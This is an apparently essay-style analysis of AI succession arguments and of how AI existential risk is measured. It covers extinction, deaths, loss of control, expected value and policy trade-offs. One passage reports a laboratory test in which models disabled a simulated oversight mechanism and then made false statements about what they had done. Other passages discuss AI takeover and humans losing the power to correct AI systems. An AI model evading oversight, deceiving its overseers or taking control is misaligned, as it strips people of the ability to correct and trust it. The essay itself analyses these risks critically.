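Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped develop reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), starts from the prediction that succession to AI or augmented humans is inevitable. He defended it in a September 2025 interview with Patel, arguing that no organization speaks for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

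Even if all of this is right, it doesn't follow that succession would be good, and Sutton accepts that some outcomes could be bad. He is optimistic for other reasons. He sees designed beings as one of the four great stages of the universe, after dust became stars, stars made planets and planets gave rise to life. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, he urges people to embrace this step "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He also says people can choose whether to see AI systems as their offspring, and he is open to change partly because he thinks the world is currently "pretty bad".

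Patel replied that Russians who were unhappy with the tsar in the 1900s had good reason to want change, but should have asked what kind of change before supporting it. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good, and said change should be voluntary. But he also predicted that succession is inevitable because nobody can organize the world to prevent it. If so, it would happen even to people who don't want it, which is hard to reconcile with voluntary change.

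*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that such views spread partly because deciding that replacement would be good can relieve the discomfort of building AI while fearing that it could end humanity. That gives AI developers reason to examine their motives, but the belief could still be true. Shiller makes the opposite accusation, that people reject replacement because they are attached to their own existence, but that would not show that they are wrong either.

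### The people already alive

The eight billion people alive today haven't agreed to be replaced. Killing them would destroy minds and relationships that are valuable according to the argument. It would also wrong them, however happy their successors were. Shiller accepts this, and his principle applies only when existing people would lose fairly little.

That restriction matters a great deal when change is rapid. Even if all births stopped tomorrow, the last people wouldn't die of old age for more than a century. The kind of decline Shiller has in mind therefore couldn't cause the extinction within ten years that Hubinger warns about. AI systems would have to kill people or turn them into something else to cause it that quickly. Shiller's argument doesn't support a future in which AI kills everyone by 2036.

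Someone who simply adds up well-being over all time might disagree, because eight billion deaths are few compared with the trillions of good lives that could follow. But most people would take this as a reason to doubt that morality is just adding up well-being.

If replacement were voluntary, it might never be complete. Shiller wouldn't stop anyone from having biological children, and some communities would surely want large families. A group of 10,000 people that doubled every generation would number about 10 million after ten generations. The species would die out peacefully only if everyone agreed to stop having biological children, or if those who disagreed were too few to sustain a population.

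### Whether successors would be conscious

On most accounts, a being that feels nothing has no welfare, so replacing people with unconscious machines could destroy most of what the argument values. Shiller thinks artificial minds could be conscious because artificial parts can increasingly do what neurons do. If a machine behaved as people do because of similar internal processes, he thinks we would have the same kind of reason to believe it has experiences as we have for other animals. Sauchelli isn't convinced that a digital system could have the kind of consciousness that people have. Shiller calls it "very reasonable" to doubt whether anyone could ever know if a machine is conscious.

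Uncertainty doesn't rule out replacement if the possible gain is large enough. Suppose replacement would produce 15 times as much well-being as humanity if the successors are conscious, and none if they aren't. If *p* is the probability that they are conscious, replacement has the higher expected value whenever:

15 × p > 1

The condition holds for any probability above about 7%. At 10%, a planner who cared only about expected well-being would go ahead despite a 90% chance of leaving a world where nobody felt anything. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the successors are conscious and miserable.

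Few people would accept that gamble. The reason to wait is that humanity could still choose replacement later, once it understood consciousness better, but couldn't reverse its own disappearance. An intelligence explosion would make waiting harder, because AI systems might gain control before anyone knew how to tell whether they were conscious.

Waiting also makes less sense if humanity is about to die out anyway. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, suggest preparing humanoid robots as heirs in case climate change or an incurable virus threatens to end the species. They require the heirs to be at least conscious *or* rational, so a robot that reasons well but feels nothing would qualify. They think even such a robot could preserve human knowledge for visitors from other planets. That might be worth doing for the same reason as saving a library from a fire, but the robot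 wouldn't have a life that could go well or badly.

### Taking humanity's side

People might also be entitled to care about humanity simply because it is theirs. In his essay *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams rejected the idea that people have to justify this concern from the point of view of the universe. He thought there was no such point of view, and that humans matter to humans whether or not they matter to anything else.

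Williams imagined wise and well-meaning aliens who come to Earth, study humans and conclude that the world would be better without them. He thought that even if nobody could fault the aliens' reasoning, people would still have to decide whose side to take. Similarly, a mother might find no mistake in Shiller's argument and still refuse to go along with it, just as she would refuse to exchange her son for a happier and cleverer boy.

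Shiller replies that attachment to one's own group also leads people to favour their own race or sex. Williams thought the cases were different, because racists usually defend their preference with false claims about intelligence or character. People who rescue a stranger because the stranger is human don't need any such claim.

A better reply is that loyalty has limits. A father may pay for his daughter's music lessons even when the money would do more good elsewhere, but he may not steal another child's medicine. Loyalty to humanity could likewise entitle people to go on existing without entitling them to mistreat conscious AI systems.

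It is also unclear who belongs to the group. Adoptive parents are as loyal to their children as other parents, and if Sutton is right that people can choose to see AI systems as offspring, some people could come to feel the same loyalty to those systems. Finneron-Burns avoids this problem by defining humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, partly because it may matter to people that human bodies are the ones achieving things. Sauchelli objects that this doesn't explain why such kinship should matter enough to guide policy. Williams would presumably have said that no further explanation is needed, but that is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already feel this loyalty.

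### Projects that outlast a person

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gave a different reason to care about humanity's survival. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asked readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age but everyone else will die 30 days after they do. In another version, people become infertile and nobody dies early. Scheffler thought that many people would lose interest in much of what they do. A cancer researcher would have little reason to continue if a cure was decades away, and even activities with no obvious connection to the future might seem pointless.

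If so, the last generations of humans would be much worse off even if nobody harmed them, and Shiller's argument holds only if they would be at most slightly worse off. Shiller replies that the last people needn't despair because they would have their artificial children for company. Danaher similarly argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that such beings could provide a "collective afterlife", meaning human-like lives that continue after people die.

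How well artificial successors could carry on human projects depends on the project. They might continue a mathematician's research or play a composer's music, if they cared about either, but they would have no use for a cure for cancer. A grandmother who teaches her family's recipes to her grandchildren might not be comforted to learn that machines have stored them perfectly, because she wants the family to eat the food.

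Scheffler later argued that valuing something usually involves wanting it to last. In *Why Worry about Future Generations?* (2018), he wrote that part of the shock of extinction comes from recognizing "how much of what we value will disappear along with the human race". His examples include friendships, family celebrations and jokes. Successors might have friendships of their own, but people who value a particular tradition don't usually think a different one of equal quality would be an adequate replacement.

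Johann Frick argues in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not only because of the welfare of the people in it. People value languages, works of art and animal species in this way, and they try to preserve them rather than produce as many as possible. If Frick is right, losing humanity would be a loss even if something equally good replaced it, just as losing the *Mona Lisa* would be a loss even if somebody painted a better picture.

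In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo argues against basing the case for preventing extinction on extra values of this kind. One difficulty is that people explaining humanity's value tend to mention language, science, art and moral thought, which other beings might also have. Another is that a real loss can still be worth accepting for a large enough gain. Final value also might not require many people. A few thousand humans in a reserve could preserve the species, much as a few thousand speakers can preserve a language, so Shiller could accept Frick's point and leave his plan almost unchanged.

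### What "avoiding extinction" can hide

Many futurists count successors as part of humanity, so Torres worries that talk of avoiding extinction can hide indifference to whether *Homo sapiens* survives. A person could sincerely promise to prevent final extinction, in which humanity leaves no successor, while working towards a world without biological humans.

Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that journalists have noticed only part of the problem. Successionists want new and independent AI systems to take over. Many others in Silicon Valley reject this, but hope to become "posthumans" themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres thinks the biological species would probably disappear under either plan. Some say they want posthumans and ordinary humans to live side by side, but Torres finds this implausible, because posthumans would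 have no reason to keep people who were "useless and in the way".

Bostrom and Ord could fairly reply that a broad definition of humanity doesn't make anyone indifferent to people. Someone can think the survival of the biological species unimportant in itself and still care very much about its members. Torres's own view is similar. It is broadly that extinction is bad because of the suffering and early deaths it involves, so there would be little wrong with a disappearance that everyone freely chose and that hurt nobody. The disagreement is therefore partly about what would happen, since Torres expects posthumans to push ordinary people aside, with or without their consent.

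That prediction is less certain than Torres suggests. It resembles MIRI's argument about superintelligence, to which Greenblatt replied that even slight concern for people might be enough to save them. The same reply applies here, and posthumans who used to be human would probably care more about people than a machine that was never human.

Some of the evidence about motives is also weak. Torres quotes Amodei's remark that uploads "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations" as a sign of the future Amodei wants. But Amodei was describing a possibility and mentioned its risks, and Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say in public that the species should die out.

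The complaint about language is stronger. When a company says it wants to prevent human extinction, most people will assume it means them and their grandchildren. If the company would also be satisfied with a world of uploads, it should say so.

### What a person is

Whether uploading kills people depends on what kind of thing a person is, a question philosophers call personal ontology. Sauchelli compares two main answers. Animalists think each person is a human organism, so a person can't continue without that organism. On the psychological approach, a person is a mind or self, which continues as long as enough memories, intentions and character traits do. Some who take this approach think the mind needs a living brain, while others think a suitable computer could also support it.

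Suppose the environment becomes so hostile that people can survive only by replacing everything except the upper part of their brains with machinery. They wake up with the same memories and go back to their families. An animalist would probably have to say that all the original people are gone, because so little of each organism remains. Sauchelli suspects that many researchers who worry about existential risk wouldn't call this extinction. If so, they shouldn't describe AI as a threat to "us" *as members of a species*.

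| Event | People are organisms | People are minds that need a living brain | People are minds that a computer could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery replaces all but the upper brain | Everyone dies | People survive | People survive |
| Everyone uploads and their bodies are destroyed | Everyone dies | Everyone dies | People may survive |
| Everyone permanently loses their memories and character, but their bodies stay healthy | People survive | Everyone may cease to exist | Everyone may cease to exist |
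| New AI systems with conscious, human-like minds outlive everyone | They are not some of us | They are not, unless they have living brains | They may be some of us |

The case of lost memories reverses the usual worry about uploading, because people's bodies would survive without their memories. Eight billion healthy members of *Homo sapiens* would be alive, so a count of survivors would show no extinction, but on some psychological views of personal identity, none of today's people would still exist.

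Parfit thought people worry too much about whether a future person would really be them. He imagined surgeons transplanting the two halves of a man's brain into two bodies, each half carrying his memories and character. Each patient wakes up believing he is the original man. They can't both be right, since they are two people, and there is no good reason to choose one over the other. Strictly speaking, then, the original man no longer exists. Yet if only one transplant had worked, he would have survived. Parfit thought a second success could hardly make the result as bad as death. He concluded that what matters is psychological continuity, and that identity doesn't matter in itself.

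If Parfit is right, Chalmers's Dave can stop worrying about whether the upload would be *him* and ask how much of his mental life it would continue, which is a matter of degree. A woman of 80 may remember almost nothing about being six, though overlapping memories connect her to the child she was. An upload that thought a thousand times as fast as a person would have a thousand years of experience in one calendar year. By then it might have little in common with the person who uploaded, even if it had never lost its memories all at once.

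Parfit's argument supports the case for uploads much more than the case for new AI systems, because an upload might continue the life of a particular person, while a system built from scratch continues nobody's life. A newborn baby belongs to humanity, but its birth doesn't save anyone else from dying. Likewise, if AI systems with minds like ours replaced everyone, some versions of the psychological approach would allow that humanity had survived, but eight billion people would still be dead.

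### What a successor would need

The argument about species can show at most that a non-human successor could have what matters. Similarly, mechanical hearts show that a heart doesn't have to be made of muscle, but not that any particular machine can pump blood. People would have to study a particular AI successor to find out whether it would have what matters.

Shiller expects artificial successors to have good lives because he assumes that designers can choose their traits. In an AI takeover, the designers have failed to choose at least one of those traits, the system's goals. His argument therefore can't justify a takeover, even if it is sound.

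Lavazza and Vilaça are more hopeful. They suggest that even a superintelligence that replaced everyone would be a kind of "super-successor", because people had created and educated it and it would carry much of what they had been and done. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother but had both good and bad descendants. Such a system would probably know a great deal about humanity, but it could know every love poem ever written without loving anyone, and run an enormous economy without anybody in it being happy.

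To judge a particular successor, people would need to know whether it was conscious, whether its life was good, and whether it had relationships or cared about achieving anything worthwhile. They would have to find out before handing over the world, and during an intelligence explosion they might have only months. They couldn't rely on the system's own statements alone, because a system trained on human writing could describe a rich inner life whether or not it had one.

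## What other measures record, and the case for keeping extinction

If the survival of the species matters mainly because of what living people have and do, a measure of AI risk could record those things more directly. The main alternatives to extinction are the number of deaths, loss of control, the expected value of the future, and separate probabilities for different outcomes. A good measure would describe an event that people can check, capture what they care about, and help them choose between the actions now available. None of the candidates does well on all three criteria.

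### Counting deaths

SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), covers the most advanced AI models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. An analysis by the California State Assembly adds that the harm must come from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few things listed in the law. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) mentions helping to create or release weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and evading its developer's control.

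A threshold of 50 deaths is easy to check and low enough to be useful to legislators, who can't wait for an extinction to find out whether their law works. They could learn a lot from an incident that killed 60 people. But under this definition, 60 deaths and eight billion deaths are the same kind of event. The definition also leaves out nearly all of gradual disempowerment, because people could lose their work and their influence over twenty years without any single incident or any deaths.

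The threshold can change too. An earlier version of the same bill, which the California State Assembly also analysed, set it at more than 100 people. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend changes to its key definitions every year, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). Annual review is sensible for a technology that changes quickly, but if the definitions change, estimates of "catastrophic risk" from different years may describe different events.

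Forecasters could drop the threshold and estimate the expected number of deaths instead. This would distinguish a local accident from a global disaster, but it would barely distinguish a disaster that kills 99% of people from one that kills everyone. The death tolls would be 7.92 billion and 8 billion, although Parfit thought the last 1% mattered more than all the rest. Humanity could also die out without a single early death if people stopped having children. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that death counts can mislead in both directions, because a large and healthy population could be permanently powerless, while the survivors of an enormous catastrophe might be able to rebuild.

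### Loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". This definition concerns power rather than deaths. Some experts think the results could be as severe as the marginalisation or extinction of humanity, while others find such scenarios implausible. The report's chapter on the subject covers only active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine people's control over them. It leaves out passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they lose control without any system resisting them, and therefore most of gradual disempowerment.

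"Extremely costly" and "impossible" also describe very different situations. If governments could regain control by shutting down every large data centre for six months, the cost would be enormous, but people would be back in charge by the end of the year. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a proposal for handling such emergencies, treats this distinction as critical. It notes that even permanent loss of control could leave humanity marginalised indefinitely rather than extinct. A forecaster who gives a 15% chance of loss of control under the international definition might be thinking mostly of the six-month shutdown.

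Definitions of loss of control differ even more elsewhere. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions from laws, research papers and other industries and found no consensus. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models can manage serious risks. Loss of control is one of four risks these developers must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. According to Stix and colleagues, the Code doesn't necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible, whereas the 2025 edition of the international report suggests that there is no clear way to regain control. The definition in a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader still. It includes any AI system that behaves contrary to its instructions,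 which, read literally, would cover a chatbot that writes more words than it was asked for.

Stix and colleagues suggest three degrees of loss of control, based on how severe the harm is and how hard it is to contain. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. A "strict" loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, and their example is human extinction. They left human disempowerment out of their study because it is so uncertain. A permanent AI takeover that kills no one therefore has no obvious place in the scheme.

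Still, loss of control is a better guide to action than extinction, because people can look for signs of it in advance, while nobody can run a small-scale test of extinction. The international report describes loss of control as requiring AI systems that are capable of undermining human control, tend to do so, and work in settings that give them the opportunity. Researchers can study all three conditions today. In one laboratory test, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. A government worried by such results can restrict what these systems may access.

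### From extinction to expected value

Expected value is the most ambitious alternative, because it is meant to capture everything people would lose. Greaves arrives at it by first defining an existential catastrophe as human extinction, then revising that definition whenever it gives the wrong answer.

Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will one day run out of usable energy, so the definition should cover only *premature* extinction. It should also allow for successors to humanity. Greaves thinks humans are special because of their intelligence and their unusually high capacity for well-being, and successors with the same qualities could take humanity's place without any catastrophe. People or their successors might also leave Earth and do well elsewhere. The revised definition is therefore the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

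Counting only extinction leaves out some terrible futures. The survivors of a nuclear war might live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilization. A worldwide dictatorship might use advanced technology to stay in power for good, or climate change might permanently reduce the number of people Earth can support. To include such cases, Greaves uses extinction as a benchmark and counts any event that is about as bad or worse.

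The next choice is whether to measure how badly things actually turn out or how badly people should expect them to turn out. If only the actual outcome counts, a man who helps a stranger across the road could cause an existential catastrophe, because the delay might change which children are born and one of them might become a dictator. Nobody could know at the time. Greaves thinks this result is strange, though perhaps tolerable, and prefers a definition based on expected value. Roughly, an event is an existential catastrophe if:

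(expected value before) − (expected value given the event) > α × (expected value before − value if humanity died out at once)

Here α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90%, but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

Suppose the future is worth 100 if people stay free, 2 if they live under a permanent dictatorship, and 0 if they die out now. People expect to stay free, but a dictatorship takes over, with a 1% chance that somebody will eventually overthrow it. The future's expected value falls to:

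0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98

That is a loss of about 97%, so the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe for either value of α. If the definition were instead based only on the best future still possible, there would be no loss, because a future worth 100 would remain possible. This is why Greaves thinks humanity's "potential", the word Bostrom and Ord use, is best understood as expected value.

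Expected value depends on which probabilities are used, and it isn't obvious which to choose. They could be one person's actual beliefs, the probabilities that the available evidence supports, or objective chances that don't depend on what anyone knows. Greaves leans towards the probabilities that the evidence supports, but people have different evidence. The engineers inside an AI company might know that its systems are beyond anyone's control while the public doesn't.

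It is also hard to define what it means for an event to *bring about* a loss of expected value. It can't mean that people's expectations fall, because extinction would leave nobody to expect anything. Greaves also imagines a dictatorship that has secretly used AI to make its rule permanent. People resist and remain hopeful until they discover the truth years later. Their expectations collapse that day, so a simple calculation would count the discovery as the catastrophe, even though it only revealed one that had already happened. Greaves's solution is to count only the losses an event causes, not those it reveals.

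Another puzzle is that once everyone knows about a catastrophe, their expectations already account for it. Someone assessing in 2023 a permanent dictatorship that began in 2010 would find no further fall in expected value. One answer is to measure the fall using the evidence people had before the dictatorship began.

Finally, Greaves requires the loss to be permanent. Otherwise the definition would include a case where a sadist creates an astronomical number of people, tortures them all and then dies, after which life returns to normal. That would be unimaginably bad, but it isn't the kind of event that people who study existential risk are trying to prevent.

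Expected value can also record improvements. If rebels overthrew the dictatorship, the future's expected value would jump back to 100, an event that Ord and a co-author call an existential eucatastrophe. A count of dead or powerless people can't show a gain above its starting point.

Expected value captures what people care about because each person can put in their own values, but that also makes it nearly impossible to check. Two people could agree on every fact about a peaceful AI takeover and still disagree about whether the resulting future was worth 5 or 90. The measure may help one person think through a decision, but it is unsuitable for a forecasting tournament.

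### Surviving and flourishing

In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the first essay in a series, the philosopher William MacAskill divides the expected value of the future into two parts:

expected value = Surviving × Flourishing

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) defines Surviving as the probability that humanity avoids a nearly worthless future this century, and Flourishing as how good the future will be if it does, as a share of the best that people could feasibly achieve. Surviving isn't the same as biological survival. Humanity might fail to survive in this sense with eight billion powerless people still alive, or might survive as a world of happy uploads.

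MacAskill's main illustration assumes an 80% chance of survival and a future that, if we survive, is only 10% as good as it could be. The expected value is then 8% of the best feasible future. Removing every risk to survival would raise it by 2 percentage points, to 10%. Making the future as good as possible, with the risks unchanged, would raise it by 72 points, to 80%, which is a gain 36 times as large. Improving the future from 10% to just 12.5% of its best would do as much good as removing every risk to survival. If MacAskill is right, even a perfect measure of extinction would miss most of the value at stake.

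The ratio of 36 depends heavily on both inputs. In a comment on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill accepts that the argument gets much weaker as a person's p(doom) rises. With a 50% chance of survival, the ratio falls to 9, and with a 20% chance it falls to 2.25. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) adds that the argument also requires a near-best future to be unlikely even if humanity survives. If humanity had an 80% chance of surviving, and could then expect a future 90% as good as the best possible one, removing the risks to survival would do more than twice as much good as perfecting the future.

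The 10% also depends on a scale that many people wouldn't accept. MacAskill says a future could be wonderful by today's standards and still fall far short of what is possible. Someone who would be delighted with a world free of poverty, disease and war might rate it 90% as good as the best possible future, not 10%, even if she and MacAskill expected the same future.

Nobody is going to solve either problem completely, so the relevant comparison is between smaller improvements. MacAskill's figures are 0.8 for Surviving and 0.1 for Flourishing. Because a gain in one is multiplied by the other, one percentage point of Flourishing is worth eight times as much as one percentage point of Surviving. That large difference could easily disappear if Flourishing is harder to change. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against focusing on Flourishing, and concludes only that the two kinds of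 work are of roughly similar priority. Governments have some idea how to protect people from an engineered virus, but it is much less clear what they should do to make the year 3000 one percentage point better.

### Separate probabilities

People could also give a separate probability for each outcome they care about, instead of a single number. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three permanent outcomes: human extinction, a collapse of civilization from which people never recover, and disempowerment. They don't estimate how likely any of them is, but they explain how to avoid some mistakes when combining such estimates.

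Extinction and permanent disempowerment overlap, because dead people have also lost their influence. Suppose a forecaster gives 8% to extinction and 20% to permanent disempowerment of any kind, including extinction. The chance of at least one happening is 20%, not the sum, 28%. A clearer profile would put each possible future in exactly one category, for example by counting disempowerment only when people survive it. All the probabilities also need the same deadline.

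It is risky to report only the chance that people recover from a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe, and the world would recover in half of those cases. A new safety measure then prevents most of the milder catastrophes and a few of the worst:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe with recovery | 10% | 2% |
| Catastrophe without recovery | 10% | 9% |
| Chance of recovery, given a catastrophe | 50% | 18% |

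Everyone is safer, but the last row makes the situation look much worse. Greenblatt's 25% estimate of extinction given a takeover could mislead in the same way. If better alignment mainly prevented takeovers by AI systems with some concern for people, the 25% would rise even though fewer people would be likely to die.

Some parts of a profile are harder to check than others. Forecasters could agree about extinction fairly quickly, but disempowerment counts only if it is permanent, and a failure to regain power by 2100 doesn't prove that people never will. Forecasters could add questions that can be answered sooner. For example, a government could test whether a power company can still replace the AI systems that run its network, and how long that would take. The result wouldn't settle whether humanity was permanently disempowered, but it would show whether people were losing the ability to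 change course.

### The case for extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of the rival companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement doesn't define extinction or specify that it means human extinction, but hardly anyone misunderstood it. Getting the same people to agree on a sentence about who should hold power once AI exceeds human abilities would have been much harder.

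This clarity is the best reason to keep extinction as a measure. Uploads and tiny surviving populations are hard cases, but most people who fear extinction are thinking of something that anyone could recognize without expert help. Greaves also observes that definitions based on extinction are the only existing ones that avoid value judgements altogether. Ord and a colleague suggested that a purely descriptive definition might help scientists discuss existential risk, since some scientific settings discourage value judgements. Greaves isn't convinced that this is enough reason to adopt one.

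Extinction is also irreversible, whereas disempowerment may not be. Any claim that a loss of power is permanent is a prediction. The people in Greaves's dictatorship have a 1% chance of overthrowing it, and their descendants might find a better opportunity. A government that isn't sure whether it understands the risks therefore has good reason to take special care to avoid extinction, because nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

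Nearly every moral view also condemns the kind of extinction that Coxon and Hubinger described. Greaves notes that philosophers disagree about whether humanity's absence would be bad. Some care only about people who will exist anyway, some give much more weight to suffering than to happiness, and some think humans do more harm than good to other animals. But people who don't think humanity's absence would be bad can still object to killing eight billion people to bring it about. Disempowerment is more divisive, because some people would welcome a wise and kind AI ruler, especially if they are badly governed now.

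Finally, extinction is hard to redefine after the fact, which makes it a useful measure when technology and institutions are changing quickly. A company's board that hasn't overruled its AI systems for ten years can still insist that it is in charge, and each year's delegation makes the next year's seem more normal. By 2036 people might use "human control" to describe an arrangement that would horrify them today, but they couldn't redefine a mass death in this way. A definition tied to living members of *Homo sapiens* also prevents developers from claiming that humanity has survived because their AI systems count as human.

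### What keeping it costs

A fixed measure can track the wrong thing. A government that promised only to prevent extinction could hand every important decision to AI systems and report that the risk had fallen, because nobody had died and the systems were good at preventing wars. The measure would show no problem, even if people wanted their power back and couldn't get it.

The biological extinction measure can also count a voluntary change as a disaster, such as everyone freely choosing to upload their minds. The organizers of the 2023 follow-up made an exception for that case, but exceptions reduce the clarity that made extinction an attractive measure.

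| Measure | Can people check it? | Does it capture what they care about? | Can it guide a decision now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Yes, apart from edge cases | Misses survivors without power, and may count chosen change as a disaster | Yes, if the decision doesn't affect other serious risks |
| Deaths | Yes | Misses lost power and the generations who would never be born | Yes, especially for smaller disasters |
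| Loss of control | Only with an agreed definition | Captures power, but not how well people live | Yes, because researchers can test for early signs |
| Expected value | No | Yes, according to each person's own values | For one person, but hardly for a group that disagrees |
| Separate probabilities | Some parts | Yes, if the list of outcomes is good | Yes, once people decide how bad each outcome is |

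### A policy that lowers one risk and raises another

Suppose governments are considering whether to put a network of AI systems in charge of preventing engineered plagues and nuclear war. To work quickly enough, the network would control laboratories and weapons everywhere, and no person could overrule it. Advisers estimate that this would cut the risk of extinction from 8% to 5%, but double the risk that people survive but are permanently disempowered, from 10% to 20%.

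If extinction is the only measure, the governments should go ahead. That would be true however likely disempowerment became, as long as extinction became less likely. If they count both outcomes equally, they should refuse, because the combined risk rises from 18% to 25%.

Most people would probably put disempowerment somewhere in between. Give extinction a weight of 1 and disempowerment a weight of *w*, so that *w* = 0.5 means disempowerment is half as bad. The policy is better if:

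5 + 20w < 8 + 10w

10w < 3

w < 0.3

Someone who thinks that life under the network would be comfortable and only slightly worse than freedom might choose a weight of 0.1 and support the policy. Carlsmith was 95% confident that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Someone who agreed, and thought such a catastrophe as bad as extinction, would choose a weight of at least 0.95 and oppose the policy. Someone who expected the AI systems to keep people alive and make them suffer could choose a weight above 1.

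The same threshold would apply if governments cared only about saving lives, with *w* as the share of people who die when humanity loses power. If disempowerment killed nobody, the policy would reduce expected deaths from 640 million to 400 million. If it killed 35% of people on average, which was Greenblatt's estimate for takeovers that leave survivors, expected deaths would rise from 920 million to 960 million.

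The answer also depends on what the advisers meant by "permanent". Suppose a woman gives truly permanent disempowerment a weight of 0.4 and so opposes the policy. She then learns that the advisers' figures include cases where people have a 30% chance of regaining power. If she thinks a temporary loss would do little harm, the weight falls to about 0.28, and she should narrowly support the policy.

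The definition of disempowerment matters just as much. If the advisers' figures for disempowerment had included extinction, as the usual definition does, disempowerment with survivors would have risen from 2% to 15%, and the policy would be better only if *w* were below about 0.23. A minister with a weight of 0.25 would then have to switch from supporting the policy to opposing it, solely because of the definition.
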